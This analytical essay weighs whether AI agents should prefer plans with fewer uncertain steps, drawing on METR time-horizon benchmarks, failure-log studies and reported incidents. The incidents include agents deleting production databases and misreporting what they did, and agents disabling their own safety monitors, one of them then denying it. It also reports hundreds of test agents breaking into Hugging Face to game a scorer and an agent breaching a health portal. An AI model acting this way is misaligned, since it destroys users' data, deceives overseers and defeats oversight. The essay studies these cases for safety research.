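Both kinds of agent reached the goal about equally often with all three models tested, but the cautious agents made far fewer failed attempts. The bold agents needed about 40% fewer calls to the model when they had useful statistics, for instance that one room lies west of another 83% of the time. Without such statistics, their guesses were mostly wrong and they saved few calls. The pattern was similar in a household task where agents could draw on common sense, except when the model wrote a formal description of the house for a separate planning program instead of planning by itself. In that setup, the bold version made fewer failed attempts than the cautious one.

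The bold and cautious plans succeeded equally often in a building where a wrong guess only blocked the move, leaving the agent in the same spot with more attempts available. If the first failed move had ended the job, a bold plan that relied on three independent connections, each 83% likely, would have worked 57% of the time. Huang and colleagues recommend bold plans for familiar, low-stakes settings and cautious ones where failure is costly. This is sensible advice for developers, but the experiment doesn't show which strategy a model would choose, because the instructions told each agent which one to use.

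The comparison is also somewhat confounded, because only the bold agents received the statistics. A cautious agent could have used them to decide which door to try first.

Huang and colleagues found that models given statistics treated them almost as facts, which is a problem for any attempt to make agents prefer plans with fewer uncertain steps. An agent that reads "83% of the time" as "always" would not count that step as uncertain, and would rate a plan full of such steps as perfectly safe. The experiment used only accurate statistics, so it didn't measure how much damage this habit does when the statistics are wrong.

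*From Assumptions to Actions* (2026) describes a planner that addresses this problem. It prompts a language model to identify the guesses in its own reasoning, such as "the apple might be in the kitchen", and to consider what would follow if each were true or false, up to three guesses deep. It then compares the possible actions by expected value. Any preference for plans with fewer uncertain steps would require identifying those steps, which this planner does, but it gives them no weight beyond their effect on expected value.

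Researchers could also ask models about their attitudes to risk, and several have estimated these attitudes from models' choices between lotteries. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that such answers predict what an agent will do. It compared models' choices in 15 standard tests of preferences with their behaviour in three games about sharing money and protecting common resources. Preferences estimated from the tests did not consistently predict behaviour in the games, but behaviour in one game helped predict behaviour in another. The tests covered fairness and concern for the environment, not uncertain steps, but a model's answers about risk could easily fail to predict its choice of plans in the same way.

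To test this directly, researchers would therefore have to observe agents at work. They could offer an agent two ways to do the same job, one with four uncertain steps and one with ten, and let it carry out whichever it chose. They could then raise the payoff of the longer plan until the agent switched, to measure how much expected value it gives up to avoid uncertain steps. They would also have to vary how reliable the steps are, because an agent that always took the four-step plan might be responding to the number of steps rather than the risk.

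## Benchmark records and analyses of failed runs

Until somebody runs such a test, most of the evidence on length comes from watching agents do the tasks they were given. Benchmarks record how often agents complete tasks of different lengths, and studies of failed runs look for where each run went wrong.

### The time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's length by how long a skilled person takes to complete it. An agent's time horizon is the task length at which METR expects it to succeed at a stated rate, usually 50%. The horizon therefore measures task difficulty rather than the agent's working time. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

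Until spring 2026, METR used 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, which take a person from a few seconds to about 30 hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes the procedure. METR times about four professionals on each task and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For 29% of the tasks this gave no usable figure, so METR relied on an expert's estimate. Each agent then attempts every task several times, a program marks each attempt as a success or a failure, and METR fits a curve to the results.

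Horizons have grown from about 4 minutes for GPT-4 to 59 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 a year later. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for the Opus 4.6 figure. There were too few long tasks to tell such agents apart, and in May 2026 METR warned that its figures above 16 hours were unreliable.

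Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, updated METR's measurements in November to include much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the best models, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. METR's first paper found a doubling time of seven months. The current pace amounts to a tenfold increase each year, so within a year agents may easily complete plans that are too long for them now.

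Most users need an agent to succeed more than half the time, and the 80% horizon is much shorter than the 50% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon was 15 minutes, a quarter of its 50% horizon. Opus 4.6's was a little over an hour, compared with 12 hours at 50%. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring it would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

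Models also do worse on work that nobody can check quickly. METR asked them to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A likely reason is that reinforcement learning, which has driven much of the recent progress, works best when a program can check the answer. The company's clean-up includes both kinds of work. The agent can tell at once whether a copy matches the original, but it may take three months to find out that the accountant needed a file.

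Horizons on real work seem to be much shorter too. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the 80% horizons that OpenAI and Google report for work inside their companies with METR-style estimates for matching models. The METR-style estimates are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. These estimates are extrapolated from other benchmarks, not measured by METR, so the true gap could be quite different. But METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks and score substantially lower when graded on the whole result instead of only what a program can test.

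### A constant chance of failure

It is a bit odd that an agent could manage an eight-hour task but not a sixteen-hour one, since a sixteen-hour task might seem to be one eight-hour task after another. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, explains this with a constant hazard rate, meaning that the agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human working time. If it has a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work, it has a 25% chance of getting through Monday's and Tuesday's. The 50% horizon is then a half-life, like that of a radioactive atom:

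P(success) = 0.5^(t/h)

Here t is the task length and h is the 50% horizon. This is the independent-step model with minutes in place of steps.

Ord found that this curve, which has one free parameter, fitted METR's early data about as well as METR's own two-parameter curve. It predicts an 80% horizon about a third as long as the 50% horizon, which is close to the quarter that METR measured for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Ord thought the fit suggested that long tasks consist of many subtasks that must all succeed, and that the agents of the time were not very good at recovering from mistakes.

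People's success rates didn't fit the curve. They succeeded about half the time on 1.5-hour tasks, so a constant hazard rate would give them a 0.4% chance at 12 hours, but they still succeeded more than 20% of the time. (Ord's essay gives 6.25% instead of 0.4% because it halves the success rate each time the task length doubles, when the formula squares the rate.) People may be better at repairing their mistakes, or the figures may mix strong and weak workers, in which case success would fall more slowly because the strong ones would account for most of the successes on long tasks.

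In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, withdrew the hypothesis for AI agents as well. The reason was an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who had fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying how long patients or machines survive:

P(success) = 0.5^((t/h)^k)

The hazard rate stays constant over time when the shape parameter k is 1, rises when k is above 1, and falls when k is below 1. Hamilton's estimates of k were below 1 for every model and clustered around 0.6, with little change as models improved. The estimate for people was about 0.37. At k = 0.6, an agent that has got through ten hours of a task is 40% as likely to fail in the next minute as it was after one hour.

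METR's own curve is log-logistic:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where β sets how steeply success falls with length. The table compares the curves for an agent with a 50% horizon of 10 hours. The row for people assumes the same horizon.

| Curve | Success at 20 hours | Success at 40 hours | 80% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard rate | 25% | 6% | 3.2 hours | 9 minutes |
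| Weibull, k = 0.6 (AI agents) | 35% | 20% | 1.5 hours | 31 seconds |
| Weibull, k = 0.37 (people) | 41% | 31% | 28 minutes | under 1 second |
| Log-logistic, β = 1 | 33% | 20% | 2.5 hours | 6 minutes |

How much an agent gains from a shorter plan depends on the shape of the curve. If these curves also describe the effect of shortening a plan, cutting one from 40 hours to 20 raises the chance of success from 6% to 25% with a constant hazard rate, and from 20% to 35% with the Weibull curve for AI agents. The second gain is much smaller but still large.

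At the short end, the curves differ on how short a task must be before an agent can be trusted with it. The Weibull and log-logistic rows for AI agents agree on 40-hour tasks, but their 99% horizons differ by a factor of 12. In the fits to METR's data, Ord puts the difference at a factor of 20 and concludes that 99% horizons are deeply uncertain. The last column can't be taken literally, because a curve that gives people less than one second of reliable work is clearly being applied outside the range where it is meaningful.

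The data aren't enough to determine which curve is right. In March 2026, METR tested about a dozen curves by how well each predicted results on a family of tasks left out of the fitting. The Weibull and log-logistic curves did similarly well. Reasonable alternatives lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%.

With a log-logistic curve, a model's estimated time horizon can also fall when its results on easy tasks improve. When METR changed Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The real Opus 4.6 sometimes failed very easy tasks, and the curve could fit those failures only by sloping gently, which also raised the predicted success rates on long tasks.

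### Does the hazard rate really fall during a task?

Ord and Hamilton compared success rates across tasks of different lengths, but did not measure the chance of failure hour by hour within a task. Like the earlier mixture of easy and hard runs, a mixture of easy and hard tasks can make the hazard rate seem to fall even if it is constant within each task. Ord's 2025 essay mentions this in a footnote.

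Suppose an agent has a half-life of 4 hours on half of all tasks and 40 hours on the other half. Its average success rate is then 51% on 10-hour tasks and 25% on 40-hour tasks. This decline is even flatter than that of the Weibull curve with k = 0.6, although the agent's hourly risk of failure stays constant throughout each task. A failure rate that declines with task length in the averaged data is therefore weak evidence that an agent halfway through a plan faces less risk per hour than it did at the start.

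Repeated attempts show how much tasks of similar length differ in how likely a model is to complete them. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, METR reports that it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had an even chance on every attempt, six attempts at a task would all end the same way only 3% of the time. Nguyen and Fithian also found, across 26 AI models, that all of a model's attempts at a task had the same result in 83% of cases. That figure would be about 60% if attempts were independent and METR's type of curve gave the correct probability of success.

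Much of the apparent randomness in benchmark results comes from fixed limits on what the agent can do. A 50% success rate on ten-hour tasks mostly means that the agent can do some of them and can't do others, rather than that it has an even chance on each one. An agent choosing a plan should therefore worry less about the number of steps and more about whether the plan includes a step it always gets wrong. Retrying that step won't help, but a different route might avoid it.

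### Why human time doesn't count steps

The half-life reading treats a longer task as one with more steps. Hilton, in *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score*, offers a different explanation for the same data. A longer task is also more likely to include one very hard subtask, and the hardest subtask may decide the outcome.

In Hilton's model, the task draws a number of random difficulties in proportion to its length, n_T, and the agent draws n_M random numbers that represent its skill. The agent succeeds if its highest number beats the task's highest. All the draws come from the same distribution, so any of them is equally likely to be the highest overall, and the agent's chance is

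P(success) = n_M / (n_M + n_T)

An agent with a score of 10 has a 50% chance on a task with a score of 10 and a 20% chance on one with a score of 40. These chances follow METR's log-logistic curve with β = 1. Hilton checked the prediction that β = 1 against METR's early fits and found values between 0.71 and 1.13 for 14 AI models, and 0.56 for people. Errors in the measured task lengths would push β below 1, which could explain why most values are a little low. METR later found that a single shared β predicted held-out tasks better than a separate β for each AI model, which also fits Hilton's model.

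Hilton concedes that the hardest-subtask model is also wrong, because agents sometimes fail at a subtask that isn't the hardest. In reply, Ord suggested a model in which an agent must pass every subtask in turn and the subtasks vary in difficulty. The half-life model and the hardest-subtask model would then be two extremes of this model. Hilton thinks the ideal model would combine both, but that the data are probably too noisy to fit such a model.

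The best plan for the company's agent depends on which explanation is right. If every minute is equally risky, the agent should cut any work it can. If the hardest subtask decides the outcome, cutting nine easy steps out of ten gains almost nothing, and the agent should pick the plan whose hardest step is easiest. That could well be the ten-step duplicate hunt if the archive service has a login page the agent can't get past.

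Nguyen and Fithian estimated how hard each of the 228 tasks was for the 26 AI models, then fitted a flexible curve, rather than a straight line, relating difficulty to human time. Difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of human time over most of the range, but it hardly changed between 2 and 30 minutes. An agent whose horizon grows from 3 minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Their statistical models predicted held-out results better than the METR-style baseline on all 12 measures, and most of the improvement came from agents with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes.

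The flat stretch is hard to explain if success depends on the number of steps. If a 30-minute task were fifteen 2-minute tasks in a row, an agent with a 90% chance on each would complete all fifteen only 21% of the time. In METR's data, the longer tasks in this stretch were barely harder than the shorter ones. Nguyen and Fithian also see no reason why the relationship should stay the same for tasks longer than those in the data, so the week-long tasks in the November update could follow yet another pattern.

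The task lengths are approximate. METR estimates that 80% of individual professionals' times fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates fall within a factor of four. Two tasks whose recorded lengths differ by a factor of two may be equally long.

Similar curves appear in other fields, but they don't reveal the cause either. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) fitted both an exponential and a logistic curve to models' results on mathematical programming problems. Both curves ranked the models in nearly the same order, and the paper treats the fitted horizons as summaries of one benchmark, not as measurements of a mechanism. *BRIDGE* (2026) estimates how long a person would need for a task from how hard models find it. It assumes that difficulty is linear in the logarithm of that time, which Nguyen and Fithian's results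 call into question for short tasks.

### Where failed runs go wrong

Success rates don't show how a run failed, so some researchers study the logs. In November 2026, Wang and colleagues published annotations of 95 failed runs by six multi-agent systems. Most of the runs came from Who&When, a public collection of runs in which agents answer research questions. Anthropic's Claude, a language model, annotated the runs, with a fresh copy reading each log in full and recording the earliest fault that led to the failure.

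In the Who&When runs, the median fault occurred 18% of the way through, and the wrong output, or the end of the run, typically came after another 67% of the run. Of these faults, 42% were wrong decisions made with adequate information. In another 26%, an agent made something up, for example by claiming to have done a check it hadn't or by passing a placeholder file path to a tool that then reported success. In 11%, an agent misread or dropped something it had been shown.

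The median could be early even if early steps were no riskier than later ones. The annotator looked for the earliest fault, and in a run with many chances to go wrong, the first fault usually comes early. If every step of a 33-step run had a 10% error rate, the median first error among runs with an error would come about a fifth of the way through. The runs also continued after the fault, which places it earlier as a share of the whole run.

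In about half of these runs, the fault that led to failure was present before the agents had done a fifth of the work, so cutting steps from the end of the plan would not have removed it. In ten runs, a manager agent gave its team a garbled or substituted version of the question before the agents had planned anything, and no choice of plan would have corrected that.

In 72% of the failed runs, evidence contradicting the error appeared in the log before the run failed. In 88% of those runs, no agent acted on it. Usually the agents didn't mention the evidence, but in 19 runs an agent acknowledged it and carried on. One agent assigned to verify a list of gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

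If this pattern is common, it is a serious problem for any preference for fewer uncertain steps. To apply that preference, an agent must know which steps are uncertain, but these agents treated wrong beliefs as settled even though their logs contained evidence against them, and a plan built on invented facts can look as if it has no uncertain steps.

The study didn't annotate successful runs, so its 72% figure has no baseline for comparison. The annotator knew that each run had failed and was looking for evidence against a particular error. Logs of successful runs may also contain many remarks that would look like ignored warnings if the run had failed. The figure therefore doesn't show how much more often ignored evidence appears in failures, or how many false alarms an agent would raise if it stopped for every contradiction.

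The annotations are also open to some doubt. Wang and colleagues report no comparison with human annotators following the same instructions, and Claude rated its confidence as high for only 38 of the 95 failed runs. They did compare Claude's labels with existing human labels for the decisive mistake in 88 runs, and the two were within one step of each other in 59% of cases. Where they differed, the fault Claude identified usually came earlier, often because a plan or a list of facts already contained the mistake that a later step acted on. This difference makes sense because the human labels mark the step whose correction would have saved the run, while Claude's labels were meant to mark where the problem began.

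A text search of the raw logs showed, without relying on Claude's judgement, that 26 of the 58 runs by one of the systems had crashed when the model provider's content filter blocked a request. In 25 of them, the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. The human labellers blamed an agent other than the coordinator for 21 of those failures. Some failures attributed to agents on long tasks are therefore failures of the surrounding software, which a better choice of plan might not prevent.

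Restoring an earlier state of the agents would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs. In 56 runs, the fault was in the plan, the instructions or the rule for stopping, so a restart would have repeated it. Wang and colleagues judge that an independent checker reading the unused evidence could have caught 74% of the faults, but they didn't test this by rerunning any tasks with one.

### Tasks that researchers lengthened

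The HORIZON benchmark gives researchers more control over task length. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, measure a task's length as the smallest number of useful actions that would complete it. Finding and buying headphones on a website counts as eight actions, however many an agent uses. They lengthen tasks by inserting further necessary steps, such as permission checks, or by joining several separate tasks into one. The benchmark covers websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots, and the researchers collected more than 3,100 runs from versions of GPT-5 and Claude.

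Performance fell as tasks got longer in all four areas, but the length at which agents failed varied widely. An agent controlling a robot may reliably move one block but fail completely when a job takes three moves in a row, while agents on websites can cope well with a similar number of steps. This is more evidence that a limit such as "at most five uncertain steps" couldn't suit every kind of work.

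The reasons for failure also changed with task length. In longer tasks, a larger share of failures came from bad planning, such as a poor division into subtasks, and from memory errors, such as forgetting a condition in the instructions. A plan with fewer steps might help with memory because the agent has less to keep track of. To avoid planning errors this way, the agent would have to rely on the skill that is failing, since choosing the safer plan is itself a planning decision.

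A language model also classified these failures. On a trial set of 40 runs, it agreed with human experts at a level of 0.84, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Two human annotators reached only 0.61 with each other, so the categories are partly a matter of opinion. The added steps may also differ in kind from the original ones. If a permission check is harder or easier than the work around it, the drop in success would partly reflect the type of step rather than the number of steps.

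### Long tasks and long plans

Nearly all of this evidence compares different tasks, while an agent choosing a plan compares different ways of doing the same task. HORIZON, for example, measures length as the fewest actions that can complete a task, so no shorter plan exists. The benchmark can show that agents struggle with tasks that need many actions, but it can't show that they would do better by choosing a shorter plan for a given task.

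Comparing long and short runs of the same task doesn't solve the problem, because failure makes runs longer. Wang and colleagues point out that repeated errors can turn a task of twenty operations into one of eighty. Suppose an agent always starts with the same plan of twenty operations, finishes if the plan works, and otherwise tries sixty more before giving up. The records would show that short runs always succeed and long runs always fail, although the agent never chose between two plans. Training agents on those records to keep their runs short might only teach them to give up sooner.

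Benchmark records are more useful as a starting estimate. Suppose the company's agent has a 50% horizon of 10 hours, and its only information about the two plans is that a person would need 2 hours for the archive plan and 20 hours for the duplicate hunt. With the same payoffs as before, the curves give these results.

| Curve | Archive plan (2 hours) | Duplicate hunt (20 hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard rate | 87%, worth €871 | 25%, worth €375 |
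| Weibull, k = 0.6 | 77%, worth €768 | 35%, worth €525 |
| Log-logistic, β = 1 | 83%, worth €833 | 33%, worth €500 |

The archive plan has higher expected utility under all three curves, so the agent needs no extra penalty on uncertain steps. The records do give it a reason to doubt a very optimistic estimate for the longer plan. As in Smith and Winkler's method, the agent should move away from its starting estimate as it learns more about the specific steps.

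Even as a starting estimate, the hunt's 20 hours may be misleading. METR says that a thousand one-hour maths problems don't make a thousand-hour task, because many workers could easily split them. Much of the hunt is comparing pairs of files, which may be closer to a five-minute task done 240 times. For that part, the agent would do better to try a few dozen pairs and count its mistakes.

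## Drastic actions by deployed agents

Whether a preference for fewer uncertain steps makes drastic actions less likely depends partly on how those actions come about. Documented incidents include both single quick commands and long chains in which many steps had to succeed.

In July 2025, the investor Jason Lemkin was building a web app with an AI agent from Replit, a software development platform. According to *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, he had spent nine days working with the agent on the app, which was for a database of business contacts, and then told it to "freeze" the code. The agent deleted the live database anyway. SFist (2025) reports that the agent also ignored an instruction to show all proposed changes first, made up reports and user data afterwards, and wrote that it had "panicked".

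Deleting a database takes a command or two, so the harmful chain of steps was very short. The agent also falsely claimed that nobody could recover the data. The Stack points out that Replit's quick-start guide described a way to roll back an app, including changes to its database, and Replit did recover the data. Any safeguard that relies on an agent's judgement of what it can undo would have worked badly here.

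It isn't clear how the preference would have affected the agent's behavior. Lemkin had asked for no changes, and waiting involves no uncertain steps, so an agent that respected the freeze would have had no reason to act. But once the agent had disregarded the freeze, the preference might not have discouraged a plan that took only one command.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

A similar case followed in April 2026 at PocketOS, a startup that makes software for car rental businesses. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Cyber Security News' *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026) reports that the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it found that a credential didn't match. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud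 provider, without asking anyone first.

The volume held the live database. The founder, Jeremy Crane, wrote about the incident online as lifeof_jer in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. One call to Railway deleted the database and all volume-level backups in nine seconds. The agent first needed an access token. According to The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds”*, it used one it had found, and the company hadn't realised that the token allowed deletions of this kind.

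Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that the outage at PocketOS lasted 30 hours. A single call by the agent deleted both the database and its backups, but The Verge notes that PocketOS eventually recovered the data.

Jacobs reports in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* that when Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed and had not verified. Presumably it had guessed that the volume belonged only to the staging environment. That guess was the uncertain step in the plan, and the effect of a preference for fewer uncertain steps depends on whether the agent counted it as one. If it didn't, the plan looked like one reliable call, and the preference would have favoured it over writing to Crane and waiting for a reply. If it did, the preference would have favoured looking up what the volume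 contained, an easy, nearly certain step that would have removed the only doubt.

An agent that recognised the doubt wouldn't have needed the preference, though. Suppose the fix was worth €50, losing the live data would cost €100,000, and the agent was 95% sure that the volume was safe to delete. Deleting it would then have an expected value of about −€4,950. An agent that maximises expected utility would reject the plan, provided it counted both the 5% chance of loss and the €100,000.

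OpenAI has described a similar near miss, in which the harm would again have taken only one action. According to Webull's *OpenAI Warns Autonomous AI Agents Could Learn To Bypass Safeguards*, a model tried to run a command that could have ended several processes, but the command timed out.

An agent can still take a short series of harmful actions at the end of a long run. OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions on long runs, and that training them to remember helped them stay within bounds for longer. Lemkin's agent disregarded the freeze after nine days of work. Nobody has shown that the length of the job caused this, but shorter jobs might prevent some deletions by giving the agent less time to lose track of a prohibition. That would be a reason to keep the whole job short, but not necessarily to choose the quickest way to finish it.

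### Routine instructions taken as permission

In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed two cases in which agents weakened the systems that monitor for misbehaviour. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that both agents considered whether to preserve the safeguards, then read ordinary coding instructions as permission to weaken them.

In the October 3 case, an agent repairing a testing system had been told earlier not to send messages while it searched the workplace chat. It treated this as a reason to switch off automatic alerts to OpenAI's security team. In the other case, which OpenAI discovered on October 6, an agent moving a program removed its monitor so that the result would match a reference version. The agent then told the user that it had not removed the monitor.

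Both harmful changes seem to have been small edits within a larger job. A developer can quickly switch a monitor back on, but it is then too late to respond in time to the alerts it never sent. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that OpenAI had seen several other cases of agents launching software with monitoring switched off.

As at PocketOS, the uncertainty was about what somebody wanted. An instruction to keep quiet during a search probably doesn't cover security alerts, and the agent could have settled the question by asking. But if the agent counts only technical failures, copying the reference version exactly has the least that can go wrong. Keeping the monitor means adapting it to the new program, which might fail, so a preference for fewer uncertain steps would have counted against this safeguard.

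OpenAI suggested that this could be "benign" over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation. An agent that wanted to escape monitoring might make the same edits and give the same reasons, so a preference for plans with fewer uncertain steps would have to work for both kinds of agent.

### A break-in that took days

The best-documented long chain is the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. It began in a test inside OpenAI, not in a product. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the incident for METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. The test, ExploitGym, asks each agent to use a specified weakness in a program to obtain a hidden string called a flag. This is impossible for an estimated 30% to 40% of the programs.

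OpenAI had meant the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and sent more than 70,000 messages and files over five days. On July 10, one agent found working Hugging Face credentials on the internet. The next day, agents got into Hugging Face's servers, and by July 12 they had spread through much of its infrastructure. About 700 agents took part. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) mentions more than 17,000 recorded events.

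The agents were looking for information about how OpenAI would score them. Most already had the flag because they had worked out how the benchmark generates it. But they had read the benchmark's paper and believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. They hoped records on Hugging Face would help them fool this check.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company's scorer checked only the flag, so the break-in gained the agents nothing. Submitting the flag they already had would have earned full marks. That would still have been cheating, but it would have taken one step and harmed nobody outside the test.

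Hugging Face repaired much of the damage by rebuilding the affected machines and replacing credentials, and it found no sign of tampering with public models or datasets. But the agents had read private data, and OpenAI says that some of them copied private evaluation data into a public dataset. Deleting that copy can't undo the disclosure to anyone who had already read it.

A preference for fewer uncertain steps may not discourage a plan like this, because a group of agents can make each step much more likely to succeed. Suppose a break-in has five stages, each with a 10% chance of success. An agent working alone would complete it about once in 100,000 attempts. If 100 agents try each stage independently and share whatever works, the whole plan succeeds more than 99.9% of the time. Attempts by copies of the same model are not independent, so the real gain must be smaller, but Wijk and colleagues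 conclude that the group reached milestones that even a very long-lived agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone.

No agent had to choose the whole plan at the start, either. The break-in grew out of attempts to find clues, and most agents joined after others had done the hardest parts. Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board during the main phase soon took part. A newcomer's next action was often to try something another agent had just shown to work, so an agent that judged only its next action would have found little uncertainty to avoid.

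Some agents accepted more uncertainty to help the group, running experiments that were likely to ruin their own tasks but might produce results useful to others. A preference for fewer uncertain steps might have discouraged these experiments, at least if each agent cared only about its own task.

### Stopping has to count for something

Whether the preference would have stopped an agent from joining the break-in also depends on how much the agent valued giving up. Suppose a pass is worth 100 points, giving up is worth zero, and the agent believes the break-in has a 10% chance of producing a pass. The break-in then has an expected score of 10 points. An agent that squares the probability, as a risk-averse principal might want, values the break-in at only one point, but it still joins because giving up is worth less.

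If the agent gets five points for honestly reporting that the task is impossible, squaring the probability does change its choice. An ordinary maximiser still joins, because it expects ten points from joining and only five from reporting, while the cautious agent reports. A fixed penalty of more than two points for each of five uncertain steps would stop an agent from joining even without the reward for honesty, but it would also make the agent give up on a lot of legitimate work.

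Before the incident, none of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI seems to have drawn a related lesson, and says it is expanding its use of graders that reward a model for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely.

A few agents refused, citing ethics in their written reasoning. "Clearly unethical. We won't," one wrote after seeing what the others were doing. Another stopped because the task didn't cover Hugging Face, but resumed when a different agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, which it took as authorisation. This is much like the mistake in the October monitoring cases. More caution about failure wouldn't have corrected it, because the agent's doubt was about permission.

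In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached Australia's Medicare Statistics Portal, which holds data about the national health insurance scheme. The case is similar to the Hugging Face break-in, though the agent's steps are less clear. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the agent accessed both public and non-public files. As at Hugging Face, nobody can undo that access. Getting into a restricted system usually takes several steps that can each fail, so a preference for fewer uncertain steps would probably have counted against the breach if the agent had an easier way to do its job. Officials complained that OpenAI took months to tell them about the breach, according to *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long' for OpenAI* (Kobie, 2026).

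### Short deletions, long break-ins

| Incident | Harmful chain | Reversible? | Effect of preferring fewer uncertain steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | A command or two | Yes, though the agent denied it | Favours deletion once the agent disregards the freeze |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | One call, using a token found earlier | Yes, after a long outage | Favours deletion unless the agent counts its guess as uncertain |
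| OpenAI monitoring, October 2026 | Apparently a small edit in each case | The edit, but not the missed alerts | Favours the edit unless the agent doubts its permission |
| Medicare portal, June 2026 | Probably several steps | No, for files already read | Probably counts against the breach |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Thousands of actions over days | Partly | Counts against it for a lone agent, much less for a group |

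Both long and short chains of uncertain steps can lead to drastic actions, so preferring fewer steps can't always make agents safer. The preference seems most useful against break-ins by a single agent and worst against quick fixes. Quick fixes are also the harm an office agent has the most chances to do, since the company's agent can delete a folder at almost any point in its work, while a break-in requires unusual skill and persistence.

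The short actions in the table were easier to reverse than the long ones. Replit's user and PocketOS both got their data back, but nobody can take back what the agents read at Hugging Face or in the Medicare portal. Copies held by someone else make a deletion easy to reverse and a leak hard to reverse. Two recoveries are little evidence, however, and PocketOS nearly lost its data permanently. A developer can conclude that a plan's length is a poor guide to how lasting its damage will be, but not that deletions are safe.

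In the short cases, the agents were wrong about what a volume contained or what an instruction allowed. A preference for fewer uncertain steps would have favoured caution only if the agents had recognised that these points were uncertain, and the annotated benchmark failures give little reason to expect that they would have.

### Incidents without a denominator

Five rows can't show how common either kind of harm is. A company notices at once when its database disappears, but it may never notice a plan that failed halfway. If agents began 100 harmful ten-step plans, and each step was 60% likely to work, fewer than one plan would succeed on average. If they also tried 100 harmful single commands that work 90% of the time, about 90 would succeed. The record would consist almost entirely of single commands, even though the agents had attempted both equally often. There is also a bias in the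 other direction, because a long break-in leaves thousands of traces and attracts news coverage.

METR's larger collection, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against a user's intentions. Of these, 18 come from METR's own tests, 24 from public documents (21 of them Anthropic's reports on its models), and two from companies that asked not to be named. METR picked the most interesting cases from its tests after a quick review, and it warns that companies may have missed or withheld much worse ones. A count of short and long chains in this collection would therefore partly reflect what METR found interesting and what Anthropic chose to publish.

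Companies can also disclose incidents late. In October 2026, OpenAI reported four more incidents, having published a voluntary framework for such reports in September. It labelled two of the four "critical" but had not discovered or disclosed them until months later (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). METR wants companies to track incidents systematically and let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones (The Decoder, *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*).

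Even a complete list of incidents would need a count of uneventful runs for comparison. *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks* reports that the company's internal monitor reviews tens of millions of agent interactions. Deletions might make up most of the incidents only because agents run delete commands far more often than they attempt break-ins. To test the safety claim, researchers would need to know how often agents chose a short plan or a long one when both were available, and how often each choice did harm.

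The agents in the Hugging Face attack were also unlike those that most customers use. About 95% of them ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the company had reduced its safeguards for the test. In a later evaluation, OpenAI found that the tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold with ChatGPT's normal software and instructions.

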